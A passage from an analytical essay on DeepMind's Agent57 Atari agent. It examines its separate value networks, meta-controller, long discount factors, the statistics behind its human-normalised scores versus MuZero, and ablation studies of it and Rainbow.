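Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues showed the problem with the single network in a small test environment called "random coin". An agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Collecting the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. A score-seeking policy should go straight to the coin, while an exploring policy should avoid it and visit the other squares. If each step earned a novelty bonus of 0.5 and β, the weight on novelty, were 0.3, a full 200-step episode would earn 30 before discounting, compared with 1 for the coin. The same network has to produce both sizes of value for the same picture, depending on the policy. As the team raised β, the score-seeking policy in Never Give Up became worse at collecting the coin.

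The same conflict appears in two Atari games. In *Surround*, trapping the opponent wins a point but sends both players back to the start, while wandering leads to new positions. Never Give Up played it about as badly as a random player, although R2D2, the agent it was built on, played almost perfectly. In *Ice Hockey*, an exploring agent favors skating around the rink over shooting at the goal.

Agent57 uses two networks, one for each kind of reward, and adds their results:

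Q(x, a, j) = Q_e(x, a, j) + β_j × Q_i(x, a, j)

Here j is the policy's number, Q_e estimates the future reward from the game, and Q_i estimates the future bonuses. The team proved that, in theory, splitting Q between two networks doesn't change its value. A value is a discounted sum of rewards, and the total is the same whether the game rewards and bonuses are added at each step or at the end, as long as both estimates are based on the same future moves. Agent57 meets this condition because the combined Q determines the moves for both. In practice, the split lets each network adjust to the size and variability of its own reward, so large bonuses no longer obscure a small game reward in training.

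### A controller that picks a policy for each episode

Never Give Up wasted much of its play because some games need little exploration, and most need less once the agent has seen everything. In Agent57, each actor has a meta-controller that chooses which of the 32 policies to play. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Here, each machine, or arm, is a policy with an exploration rate β and a discount factor γ.

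1. In the first 32 episodes it tries each arm once.
2. In later episodes it picks an arm at random half the time.
3. In the other half it gives each arm a rating, the arm's average score in recent episodes plus √(1/N), where N is the number of times it played the arm in those episodes. It picks the arm with the highest rating.
4. The actor plays the whole episode with that arm's β and γ.
5. The controller records the game score without bonuses or discounting, and drops the oldest episode from its records.

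The term √(1/N) favours arms that the controller has rarely tried. An arm that averaged 10 over 16 episodes gets 10.25, and an arm that scored 9.5 in its only episode gets 10.5, so the controller picks the less tested one. But the term is at most 1 for any arm played recently, and many games have scores in the thousands. If the controller works on raw scores, as the published formula implies, the term will hardly matter in those games, and nearly all the exploration among arms will come from the half of the choices made at random.

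The controller uses only recent episodes because the agent keeps changing. A policy that was useless early in training may be the best one later, and old results would hide this. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give the length of this record as 160 episodes in the paper's text and 90 in its list of settings. Over 160 episodes, the controller's random choices alone would try each policy two or three times.

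Step 5 uses undiscounted scores, which compares all 32 policies on the same basis. The same positive rewards add up to a larger total under a high discount factor than under a low one, so discounted totals would favour farsighted policies regardless of how well they played.

A separate controller, with a much longer record of 3,600 episodes, chooses the policy for the games that count toward the published results. Its choices varied by game, as DeepMind expected. On *Skiing* it soon settled on a very high discount factor, while on *Hero* it mostly chose strong curiosity and a short horizon. On *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond* it chose exploratory policies early in training and moved to policies that pursued long-term score.

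### Why *Skiing* and *Solaris* need a longer view

The controller can only pick from a list of discount factors, and DeepMind added higher values to that list. In Agent57, the eight policies with the least curiosity have discount factors (γ) between 0.997 and 0.9999. The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows quickly in that range. The agent chooses an action every four frames, or 15 times a second, so we can convert the horizon to playing time and calculate how much a reward one minute (900 steps) away is worth now.

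| Discount factor | Horizon in steps | Horizon in playing time | Present worth of a reward one minute away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7 seconds | 0.01% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 22 seconds | 7% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 11 minutes | 91% |

*Skiing* gives its reward only at the end of a run. If a run lasts a minute, Never Give Up's highest discount factor, 0.997, shrinks the penalty for missing the first gate to 7% of its full size, which is easily lost in the noise of the estimates. A factor of 0.9999 keeps nearly all of the penalty. But the value then depends on everything in the next ten minutes and varies a lot from one run to the next, so the agent needs much more practice to estimate it. This is one reason *Skiing* was the last game on which Agent57 passed the human baseline.

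*Solaris* has delayed rewards too, but it also requires memory. The player moves across a map to look for enemies and scores points many steps later, after a fight on another screen. The agent has to connect those points with its earlier moves on the map. The discount factor determines whether the later reward counts, but the recurrent network also has to learn what to remember in the meantime.

The learner trains the memory on short stretches of play. It compares the network's predictions with what happened. To adjust what the network stored, it traces each error back as far as the start of the stretch. R2D2 and Never Give Up used stretches of 80 steps, or about five seconds of play. Agent57 uses 160 steps, or about eleven seconds. The agent can still value rewards beyond the end of a stretch, because its estimate for the last step includes them, and it can carry a memory over from an earlier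 stretch. But it gets direct training in what to remember only over those eleven seconds.

When the team applied each change separately to R2D2, the higher discount factor helped most on *Skiing* and the longer stretches helped most on *Solaris*. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wrote that R2D2 with γ fixed at 0.9999 passes the human baseline on *Skiing*, but the average in their table is −4,596, slightly worse than the human −4,337.

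### Principles, engineering and numbers

These parts are of three kinds, though the critic who saw a heap of band-aids treated them all alike. Some are based on an idea that someone could explain without mentioning Atari or any particular computer. Some exist because the agent runs on hundreds of actors at once. Others are just numbers that the developers chose.

| Part | Weakness it answers | Kind |
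| --- | --- | --- |
| Double DQN | Estimates that are too high | General principle |
| Prioritised replay | Time wasted on experience that teaches little | General principle |
| Dueling architecture | Slow learning where the choice of action hardly matters | General principle |
| Parallel actors and one learner | Slow collection of experience | Engineering for scale |
| Recurrent memory | One screen does not show everything | General principle |
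| Replay of stretches with stored summaries | Old memories that no longer fit the network | Engineering for scale |
| Compression of values | Scores of very different sizes | General principle (doubtful) |
| Retrace | Misleading lessons from exploratory moves | General principle |
| Episodic novelty | Curiosity that fades for good | General principle |
| Features the agent can control | Bonuses for meaningless changes on the screen | General principle |
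| Lifelong novelty | Familiar places that look new in each episode | General principle |
| Family of policies | Curiosity that the agent cannot switch off | General principle |
| Separate value networks | Bonuses that drown out the score | General principle (doubtful) |
| Meta-controller | One balance of exploration and foresight for every game | General principle (doubtful) |
| Discount factors up to 0.9999 | Rewards that come minutes later | Numerical setting |
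| Training stretches of 160 steps | Memory trained over too short a time | Numerical setting |
| Limit of 5 on α, maximum β of 0.3, 32 policies, 10 neighbours | Unstable training, or too much or too little exploration | Numerical settings |

The compression of values and the separate networks could both be called engineering, because they are meant to make the values easier for a neural network to learn without changing which play is best. They belong with the principles, though, because the difficulty they address arises wherever rewards differ greatly in size. A delivery robot that earned a large reward for each parcel and a tiny one for saving power would have the same difficulty, however many computers it used.

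The meta-controller is a harder case because it chooses based on results, as Sutton recommends, but from a list of 32 pairs that people wrote. It also has settings of its own, such as the length of its record and the share of random choices. It could not discover that a task needs a horizon of 100,000 steps, because nothing on its list goes beyond 10,000. DeepMind had replaced a single hand-picked value with a hand-written list and a way to choose from it, which is a real gain for tasks within the list's range. This design also makes it hard to judge the controller separately from the value of 0.9999, since R2D2 was unstable across the games when that value was fixed, and a controller without it on the list could not have used the horizon that *Skiing* needs.

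The twelve principles in the table may be a weaker result for DeepMind than they look, because almost anything sounds like a principle if it is described abstractly enough. A chess program's opening library could pass as "reuse solutions that worked before". The score comes from a particular version of the idea, with particular numbers in it, which the label leaves out. A sound idea may also do well because it happens to suit the benchmark. Never Give Up beat the human baseline on three of five ordinary games when its developers hid the score and left it only the bonus. In *Breakout*, it learned to stay alive because a longer game offers more to see. Game designers usually reward players for surviving and reaching new places, so curiosity is a better guide in their games than it might be in bookkeeping.

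The table can also make a part look narrower than it is, because the problem that prompted an idea is poor evidence of how widely it applies. The developers' example for the high discount factors was *Skiing*, but the values themselves aren't specific to any game. When the developers gave R2D2 a controller that could choose those values, it also found a new way to play *James Bond*. Ordinary R2D2 with Retrace had learned to finish the game with about 30,000 points, while the version with the controller delayed finishing and scored about 140,000. The change didn't have to be designed for *James Bond* to help there, because many tasks involve a trade-off between finishing now and earning more later.

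The features the agent can control are described without reference to any particular game, but they assume that an action changes something by the next observation. This suits Atari well, because a joystick move shifts a figure on the screen almost at once. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge in the Never Give Up paper that the effect may take longer to appear in other environments. If an agent had to choose medicines that take a week to work, two successive daily readings would not show which one it had given, and its features could leave out what it controlled.

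## Read the headline score

DeepMind credits Agent57's parts with beating the human benchmark in 57 out of 57 Atari games. That count leaves out how large each win was, how reliable it was and how well the human played, all of which affect how much success there is to explain.

### From game points to percentages

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues calculate the human-normalised score for each game like this:

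human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The capped score counts anything above 100% as 100% and anything below zero as zero:

capped score = max(min(human-normalised score, 1), 0)

In *Venture*, random play scores 0, the human 1,187.5 and Agent57 2,623.7, giving Agent57 a normalized score of 221%, or 100% after capping. In *James Bond*, random play scores 29, the human 302.8 and Agent57 about 135,785, giving it a normalized score of 49,582%, which is also capped at 100%.

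The *James Bond* percentage is so large partly because the formula divides by the human's margin over random play, which was only 274 points. This one game accounts for 18% of Agent57's mean. The mean is 4,766% over all 57 games and 3,966% over the other 56.

The score also depends on the figure for random play, and researchers do not always use the same one. DeepMind put random play in *Video Pinball* at 0. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) puts it at about 15,721, close to the human score of 17,668. With that figure, Agent57's score on the game would rise from 5,617% to about 50,200%, and its mean over all 57 games would rise by nearly 800 percentage points, without any change in how it plays. The capped score would stay at 100%.

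### Agents A and B

In the announcement, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used an invented example to show that an average can hide failures on some tasks. Two agents attempt the same twenty tasks. Agent A scores 500% on eight of them, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight. Agent B scores 150% on every task.

| Statistic | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 240% | 150% |
| Median | 200% | 150% |
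| Capped mean | 60% | 100% |
| Tasks at human level or above | 12 | 20 |

Agent A has the higher mean and median, although it can't do eight of the tasks at all. DeepMind concluded that Agent B has the more general ability.

Counting the tasks on which an agent reaches 100% also has a weakness, because a small difference in score near 100% can change the count. Suppose agent C scores 101% on all twenty tasks, while agent D scores 99% on one and 1,000% on the other nineteen. C has the higher count, twenty to nineteen, even though D is almost as good on one task and about ten times as good on the rest. The capped means, 100% and 99.95%, at least show how small D's shortfall is.

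### Agent57 against MuZero

MuZero is the real counterpart of agent A. In the comparison that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues published, the better agent depends on the statistic. (The 5th percentile is the score below which about 5% of an agent's games fall.)

| Statistic | Agent57 | MuZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.92% |
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
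| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| 40th percentile | 1,091% | 1,173% |
| 30th percentile | 615% | 503% |
| 10th percentile | 184% | 76% |
| 5th percentile | 116.67% | 0.03% |

MuZero scored below the human baseline on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall*, *Private Eye*, *Skiing*, *Solaris* and *Venture*. It reached 22% on *Private Eye* and under 4% on each of the others, and these six games account for the whole gap between its capped mean and 100%. Yet MuZero had the higher average score on 33 of the 57 games and Agent57 on 23, with a tie on *Boxing*. That tally is rough because many of the differences are tiny and DeepMind took MuZero's scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning it under the same conditions.

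Choosing a summary statistic means choosing a definition of generality. The mean suits someone who values every improvement, however far above human level, but a few games with low human scores can dominate it. The median avoids that problem, but with 57 games ranked by score, it is the score on the 29th, so an agent could score zero on 28 games without lowering it. Agent57's median is its score on *Yars' Revenge*, and MuZero's is its score on *Seaquest*, where Agent57 did almost exactly as well.

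In *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, Fan (2021) adds that developers can raise the median by adjusting settings for the games with scores near the middle. He recommends reporting the mean and the median together. That wouldn't have helped with agents A and B, since A has both the higher mean and the higher median.

The count, the capped mean and the low percentiles fit DeepMind's definition best. If intelligence means doing "sufficiently well" on a wide range of tasks, a huge score on *Beam Rider* shouldn't make up for learning nothing in *Venture*. Legg and Hutter's formula similarly limits how much one environment can contribute, because none can give a total reward above 1. Fan objects that capped scores don't show how well an agent plays once it passes the human score, and that they put Agent57 ahead of MuZero although MuZero wins on the mean and median. This objection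 is good if the question is which agent plays better on most games, but DeepMind was asking how many games an agent can learn to play competently.

Agent57's 5th-percentile score of 116.67% is weak evidence of how well it plays hard games, although DeepMind prefers this measure and its announcement describes it as performance on the hardest games. The figure lies between Agent57's scores on *Private Eye*, which is hard, and *Pong*, which Toromanoff and colleagues left out of one of their experiments because it was too simple. *Pong* comes near the bottom because its maximum of 21 points is a human-normalized score of only 118%. MuZero's 5th percentile of 0.03% does reflect real failures, on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*, so Agent57's lead at the bottom of the range is real.

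### Thin margins on *Skiing* and *Private Eye*

Agent57's lowest score is on *Skiing*, where all the scores are negative because a slower run costs more points. Random play gets −17,098.1, the human −4,336.9 and Agent57 −4,202.6, so its human-normalised score is:

(−4,202.6 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 12,895.5 / 12,761.2 ≈ 101.1%

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give −3,272 as the best possible score in Skiing, which works out at 108.3%. Toromanoff and colleagues list the same number as the human world record, so it may be only the best result anyone has reported. Either way, a score near 100% is close to the best known result, so it is respectable, and better than the same percentage in a game where much higher percentages are possible.

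Agent57's lead over the human is 134.3 points, which is small relative to the noise in its score. DeepMind reports that score as −4,202.6 ± 607.9. If 607.9 is the standard deviation across the six training runs, the average has a standard error of about 248 points, nearly twice the lead. A conventional 95% interval for the human-normalized score would run from roughly 96% to 106%.

On the same reading, at least one of the six agents must have skied worse than the human. If six scores average 134.3 points above the human score and none falls below it, their standard deviation can be at most 134.3 × √6, or about 329. The reported value is almost twice that. By the same calculation, at least one agent must have scored below the human on *Private Eye*, where Agent57 averaged 79,716 ± 29,515 and the human scored 69,571. Agent57's lead there was 10,145 points, which would allow a standard deviation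 of at most about 24,900 if no agent had scored below the human.

Agent57 beat the human on all 57 games when its scores were averaged over six runs, but probably not every agent that DeepMind trained did so. A repeat of the experiment could easily give 55 or 56. The *Skiing* result was probably not pure luck, since a version of R2D2 with the meta-controller also averaged slightly better than the human on that game. Still, the exact number 57 is much less certain than the finding that Agent57 learned to play games on which MuZero made no progress.

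### Which human?

Agents' scores are usually compared with a human games tester's. Toromanoff and colleagues call the tester's score a beginner baseline and propose using human world records instead. Records were available for 58 of the 61 games they used. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median record is about 4,400%.

The tester's skill, measured against the records, also varies widely from game to game. On *Skiing*, the tester covered 92% of the distance from random play to the world record. The figure is 68% on *Private Eye*, 0.4% on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 0.02% on *Video Pinball*. A score of 100% can therefore mean near-record play in one game and little better than random play in another.

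Toromanoff and colleagues scored Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, against the records. Its median was about 200% on the usual scale but 4.2% against the records, and it beat the record on only two games. Their list includes records for 54 of Agent57's games. By the same calculation, Agent57's median on those games is about 39%, and it beats the record on 15 of them and ties it on *Boxing*. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scores 197% against the tester and 0.8% against the record of 1,219,200 points.

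These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the agents. Players set many of the records over several hours, while DeepMind stopped each of Agent57's games after 30 minutes. In a game like *Atlantis*, where a good agent never dies, the score mostly depends on how long it is allowed to play. But when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter conditions, removing the 30-minute limit raised its median score only from 2.61% to 2.83%, so the limit explains little of the typical gap between agents and record holders. Another problem is that in *Asterix*, the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million. Agent57 averaged 991,384 there, just under the listed record of 1,000,000, so its score shows little about whether it could outplay the record holder.

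An average can still mislead when the baseline is changed to world records. Fan calculates that Agent57's mean against those records is 125.92%, which sounds superhuman even though the agent falls below the record on most games. A few very high scores, such as 1,093% on *Star Gunner*, raise the mean above 100%. Fan uses this mean to rank an agent he helped develop, GDI-H³, above Agent57.

World records are the right comparison for a claim that an agent plays better than any human. DeepMind formally claimed that Agent57 beat the standard human baseline, and a competent tester is a reasonable standard for "sufficiently well". In its announcement, DeepMind went further and said Agent57 performed better than humans on the hardest Atari games, but the world record on *Montezuma's Revenge* is about 130 times Agent57's score.

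### The best moment in training

The published scores also depend on when DeepMind measured them. A separate program tested each agent throughout training. DeepMind averaged the results over six runs for Agent57 and three for the other agents it trained, then reported the highest value this average reached.

Taking the maximum tends to select lucky measurements. If an agent's true level were exactly 100% and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest of 100 independent measurements would average about 105%. Measurements taken close together in training are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller, but Agent57's entire lead on *Skiing* is one percentage point. Averaging the runs before taking the maximum inflates the score less than picking the best run would. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend fixing the measurement points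 in advance and averaging 100 consecutive episodes at each.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) cite Agent57 as an example of reporting the maximum score in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They found that this choice can reverse a comparison. The developers of the CURL algorithm used a similar method and reported better results than an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal's team evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL.

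### Too few runs and better statistics

Agarwal and colleagues also tested how far results from a few runs can be trusted. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game. They then drew small sets of runs at random and treated each set as a separate experiment. The medians varied so much that one algorithm could appear better than another just by chance. A reliable median would have needed about 50 to 100 runs.

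Few laboratories could afford that on the full set of games, where even five runs per game take more than 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend getting more information out of the runs that researchers can afford:

- **Bootstrap confidence intervals.** A program redraws each game's runs at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range. With only three runs per game, that range tends to be too narrow.
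- **Performance profiles.** A graph shows what share of all runs exceeds each possible score, so readers can see failures as well as averages.
- **The interquartile mean.** Researchers discard the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and average the rest. A result like the one on *James Bond* then has little effect, and the estimate is steadier than the median.
- **The optimality gap.** This is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target such as 100%.
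- **The probability of improvement.** This is the chance that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen game.

The interquartile mean alone would be a poor way to judge Agent57. Calculated from the published game averages, it is about 2,140% for Agent57 and 2,970% for MuZero. It discards the lowest quarter of scores, which includes all six of MuZero's failures, so it leaves out the evidence for DeepMind's claim.

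The optimality gap keeps that evidence. With a target of 100%, it is roughly 100% minus the capped mean, which gives about 10% for MuZero and zero for Agent57. If DeepMind calculated it run by run, as Agarwal and colleagues propose, Agent57's gap would probably be slightly above zero because of *Skiing* and *Private Eye*. Agarwal's team also found some support for DeepMind's complaint about averages. Among the Atari agents they compared, newer ones typically did better on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were below human level.

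Some later papers have adopted these tools. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) uses the interquartile mean, the optimality gap, performance profiles and bootstrap intervals. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) uses all of these except the optimality gap, adds the probability of improvement, and still reports ordinary means and standard deviations. Two papers are too few to show how common the practice is, and the second departs from the recommendations by treating non-overlapping intervals as proof of a difference at the 5% significance level, although Agarwal and colleagues advise against sorting results into significant and not significant.

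## Remove the parts one at a time

Agent57's total score doesn't show which parts of the agent produced it. Researchers test this with ablations, in which they retrain the agent from scratch with one part missing. If the score falls a lot, this agent needs the part for these tasks. If the score barely changes, the part may be useless, or another part may be doing the same job. Researchers can also start from the older, simpler agent and add one part at a time. The two methods sometimes give different results, including for parts that Agent57 inherited.

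### Rainbow's six parts

DeepMind had tested an earlier collection of fixes this way. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six extensions of DQN. Agent57 also has four of them in some form: Double DQN, prioritised replay, the dueling architecture and multi-step learning (targets that include the rewards from several steps). The other two were distributional learning (predicting the whole spread of possible totals instead of their average) and noisy networks (exploring through random noise in the network's weights).

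With the same settings for all 57 games, Rainbow reached a median human-normalised score of 223%, compared with 79% for DQN. It matched DQN's final performance after 7 million of its 200 million training frames. The team then removed each part in turn.

| Part | Median score when added to a simpler agent | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prioritised replay | 117% to 140% (added to Double DQN) | Large drop |
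| Multi-step learning | No figure | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | 79% to 164% | Drop, but only after 40 million frames |
| Noisy networks | 79% to 118% | Smaller drop, with slight gains in some games |
| Dueling architecture | 117% to 151% (added to Double DQN) | No significant difference |
| Double DQN | 79% to 117% | Little difference |

The middle column is rough because some of its scores come from different papers. Even so, the dueling architecture seems to help when added, though removing it makes little difference. Its effect also varied by game, with gains on some and losses on others that the median doesn't show. Hessel and colleagues concluded that all but one of the parts gave clear benefits, which is generous since two of them barely changed the median.

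The Rainbow team had a good explanation for why Double DQN, which corrects estimates that are too high, was unnecessary in their agent. Rainbow's distributional part could only represent totals between −10 and +10, and the actual totals were often above 10. Rainbow therefore tended to underestimate them, and the upper limit probably prevented much of the overestimation that Double DQN corrects. The idea behind Double DQN was still sound, and the team expected it to matter more with a wider range.

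### The same test on smaller tasks

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimated that producing the evidence for Rainbow took about 34,200 hours on a graphics processor, based on training one agent five times on each game at five days per run. They asked whether experiments that needed less computing time would have led to the same conclusions, and whether the results were too specific to Atari.

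They repeated the additions and removals on four classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on five miniature Atari games played on a 10-by-10 grid. The control tasks took little enough computation to run 100 times each, which mattered because their first attempt, with ten runs, had been inconclusive.

The full combination was still the best overall, so Rainbow's success did not come only from fitting Atari. But distributional learning, one of the more important parts in the original study, sometimes hurt performance. Adding it to DQN could lower performance on the control task Acrobot and the miniature *Freeway*, and removing it from Rainbow could raise performance on the control task MountainCar and the miniature *Seaquest*.

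Obando-Ceron and Castro found another large gain by changing DQN's optimiser and loss function, which Rainbow's ablations had not tested. DQN originally used the RMSProp optimiser, which decides how to adjust the network's weights, and the Huber loss, a measure of error that limits the influence of very large mistakes. When they trained DQN with a newer optimiser, Adam, and ordinary squared error, it sometimes beat the full Rainbow agent on the small tasks. On 60 full Atari games, the new pair was far better than the old one. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to work better than squared error, so the DQN developers' choice was sensible for their optimiser.

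Rainbow used the Adam optimiser, so some of its lead over the published DQN scores may come from Adam rather than from the six parts it combines.

### One technique against Rainbow

According to a news item titled *Solve RL With This One Weird Trick*, a basic agent with a trick borrowed from image generation was the new Atari champion. The item was almost certainly about *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021). Spectral normalisation had been used to steady the training of networks that generate images. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a table of weights. The technique estimates the most that this can stretch any input, then divides all the weights by that factor.

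The team applied this to a single layer, the one before the output, and kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the plain agent. Its best agent was C51, which is DQN with distributional learning, so the "basic" agent already had one of Rainbow's six parts. These scores cover 54 games:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN, earlier published result | 217% | 78% |
| DQN with Adam | 358% | 119% |
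| DQN with Adam and spectral normalisation | 720% | 178% |
| C51, as Hessel and colleagues ran it | 523% | 147% |
| C51, as Gogianu and colleagues ran it | 779% | 182% |
| Rainbow | 855% | 227% |
| C51 with spectral normalisation | 1,073% | 248% |

The normalised agent beat Rainbow's median by 21 points, but the two teams' versions of plain C51 differed by 36 points. A fair comparison would require training Rainbow in the same code. The increase from 182% to 248% is better evidence, because one team measured both agents the same way. "Champion" was also an exaggeration, since R2D2 had already reached a median of 1,936% after much more play.

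Gogianu and colleagues suspected that the technique worked in two ways, by making the agent's value estimates smoother and by changing how the network learned. In tests with 2,400 small agents, smoothness had only a weak and inconsistent relation to performance. The team then imitated the technique's effect on the size of the training updates, without smoothing anything, and recovered most of the gain, so the benefit came mainly from better optimisation.

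This gives some support to the critic who saw only band-aids in DQN's successors, because an idea from another field, applied to one layer, did about as much as five specialised additions. But normalisation might improve Rainbow as well, so the five additions weren't necessarily fixing the same problem.

### Agent57's ablations on ten games

DeepMind tested most of Agent57's changes on ten games that it called the "challenging set". Most have rare or late rewards, although the set includes *Pong*. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wrote that performance fell by more than 20% when they removed the separate networks for score and novelty. They published average scores for several versions, so we can calculate the capped mean and see where each version failed.

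| Version | Capped mean on ten games | Games below the human baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent57 | 100% | None |
| Agent57 with short training stretches | 100% | None |
| Never Give Up with separate networks but no meta-controller | 89.2% | *Skiing*, *Private Eye* |
| Never Give Up with the meta-controller but one network | 81.5% | *Surround*, *Pitfall*, *Private Eye*, *Freeway* |
| R2D2 with the meta-controller | 82.5% | *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall*, *Private Eye* |

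On these figures, using one network instead of two lowers the score by 18.5 points, a slightly smaller drop than DeepMind reported. *Surround* accounts for nearly half of it. R2D2 plays that game perfectly without any novelty bonus, so the separate networks there are correcting a problem that an earlier fix introduced.

The "random coin" grid world suggests that the problem is not unique to *Surround*. Under a large novelty bonus, the agent with separate networks collected the coin much more reliably than the agent with a single network. The developers add that the conflict would disappear if the episode continued after the agent took the coin, because both kinds of policy could then start by taking it. That is a prediction about when separate networks will help, which is one mark of a core insight. But the developers built the grid world to produce this conflict, so the experiment can't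 show how common it is elsewhere.

Without the meta-controller, the agent scored −19,818 on *Skiing*, worse than random play. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the controller itself, since the controller also made the very high discount factors usable. DeepMind reported that adding the controller to R2D2 raised the capped score on the ten games by close to 20 points. The controller helped Never Give Up less once that agent had separate networks. The developers thought the benefits of the controller and the separate networks overlapped slightly, because the controller can choose a smaller novelty bonus when the bonus outweighs the score.

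Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also claimed that every improvement was necessary for a consistent 100%. Their averages don't support this for the longer training stretches, because Agent57 beat the human on all ten games without them. Short stretches did lower the human-normalised score on *Solaris* from 387% to 144%, a drop the capped score doesn't show. On four of the other games the short version did slightly better, by margins well within the noise of three to six runs.

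### A simpler agent on all 57 games

The controller's contribution looks large on the ten games because earlier agents failed at them. DeepMind also tested R2D2 with the controller, which it called R2D2 (bandit), on the whole suite. That version should be compared with R2D2 (Retrace), which uses the same learning rule but has no controller.

| Statistic | R2D2 | R2D2 (Retrace) | R2D2 (bandit) | Agent57 |
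| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games above the human baseline | 52 | 52 | 54 | 57 |
| Capped mean | 94.33% | 94.20% | 96.93% | 100% |
| Mean | 4,622% | 3,518% | 5,462% | 4,766% |
| Median | 1,936% | 1,458% | 2,358% | 1,933% |

Over 57 games, the controller adds two wins and 2.73 points of capped score. This gain is smaller than the ten-game result mostly because it is averaged over more games. If the whole gain came from those ten games, an average of 2.73 points over 57 games would be an average of about 16 points over ten.

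R2D2 (bandit) has no novelty bonus, episodic memory or separate networks, yet its mean and median are higher than Agent57's. Its average score is higher on 44 games, Agent57's is higher on 11, and they tie on two, though many of the differences are small. R2D2 (bandit) beats the human score on 54 games, including a very narrow win in *Bowling*, where it scored 161.8 and the human scored 160.7.

Agent57's remaining parts therefore account for three more wins, on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall* and *Private Eye*. These are large improvements. On *Pitfall*, R2D2 (bandit) averaged zero points, while Agent57 averaged 18,756. All three games require long sequences of actions before they give rewards, which is the problem the novelty parts were designed to solve. The ablations support DeepMind's explanation of those parts, but also show that they are specialised. The simpler agent would probably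 do better on tasks that give frequent rewards.

How strongly this supports DeepMind's case depends on which tasks matter. Under its definition of intelligence, scoring below the human benchmark on three games is a serious defect, even though R2D2 (bandit) reached 63% on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 58% on *Private Eye*. Giving up some average score to fix that defect is reasonable. But only three of the 57 games needed the extra parts, and we can't tell from Atari how common such tasks are elsewhere.

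The table also shows that replacing R2D2's original rule with Retrace, which discounts lessons from exploratory moves, lowered the mean and median by about a quarter and did not increase the number of wins. Retrace may still help Agent57, whose exploring policies give it more to correct, but the R2D2 comparison provides no evidence that it does.

### When parts depend on each other

Suppose an agent scores 50 without parts A and B. Adding either one changes nothing, but adding both raises the score to 90.

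| | Without B | With B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without A | 50 | 50 |
| With A | 50 | 90 |

A researcher who adds the parts one at a time will conclude that both are useless. If the researcher instead starts with the complete agent, removing either part will lower the score by 40 points. Adding up those losses gives 80 points, twice the real gain, because removing either part also disables the other.

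The opposite happens when either part alone is enough to reach 90. Each part then looks valuable when added but useless when removed, much like Double DQN in Rainbow. A researcher who relied on the removal results might delete both parts and lose 40 points.

A discount factor of 0.9999 and the meta-controller depend on each other in roughly the first way, so we can't sensibly divide the credit for *Skiing* between them.

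Testing every combination would reveal these dependencies, but Rainbow's six parts give 64 combinations, which would take about 2.2 million hours of computing at 34,200 hours each. Agent57's twelve general principles would give 4,096 combinations, each needing much more computing. Developers have to choose a few comparisons, and pairs of parts that address related weaknesses are usually the most informative.

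### Changes that nobody listed

An ablation can only show the effects of parts that the researchers thought to vary. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined two popular algorithms, TRPO and PPO, that train a policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated values. PPO's best-known feature is clipping, which limits the benefit of changing the policy a lot in one update. The team found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from details that appeared only in the code or that papers described as minor.

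*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises evidence that PPO performed about the same with clipping switched off, and that TRPO matched PPO once it had the same additions. The survey also cites a list of 37 details that researchers need to reproduce PPO's results on Atari. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

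In 2018, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made a broader complaint about machine learning papers, warning that authors often credit a new architecture with gains that come from tuning its settings. Incentives help explain why this persists. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI researchers use the same metrics to judge systems and to improve them, so performance can rise faster than anyone's understanding of the reasons.

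This problem is less likely to affect Agent57's internal comparisons than comparisons between laboratories, because DeepMind ran R2D2, Never Give Up and Agent57 with largely the same settings. It is more likely to affect the comparison with MuZero, which is a different kind of algorithm and whose scores came from another paper.

### Many small gains or a few large ones

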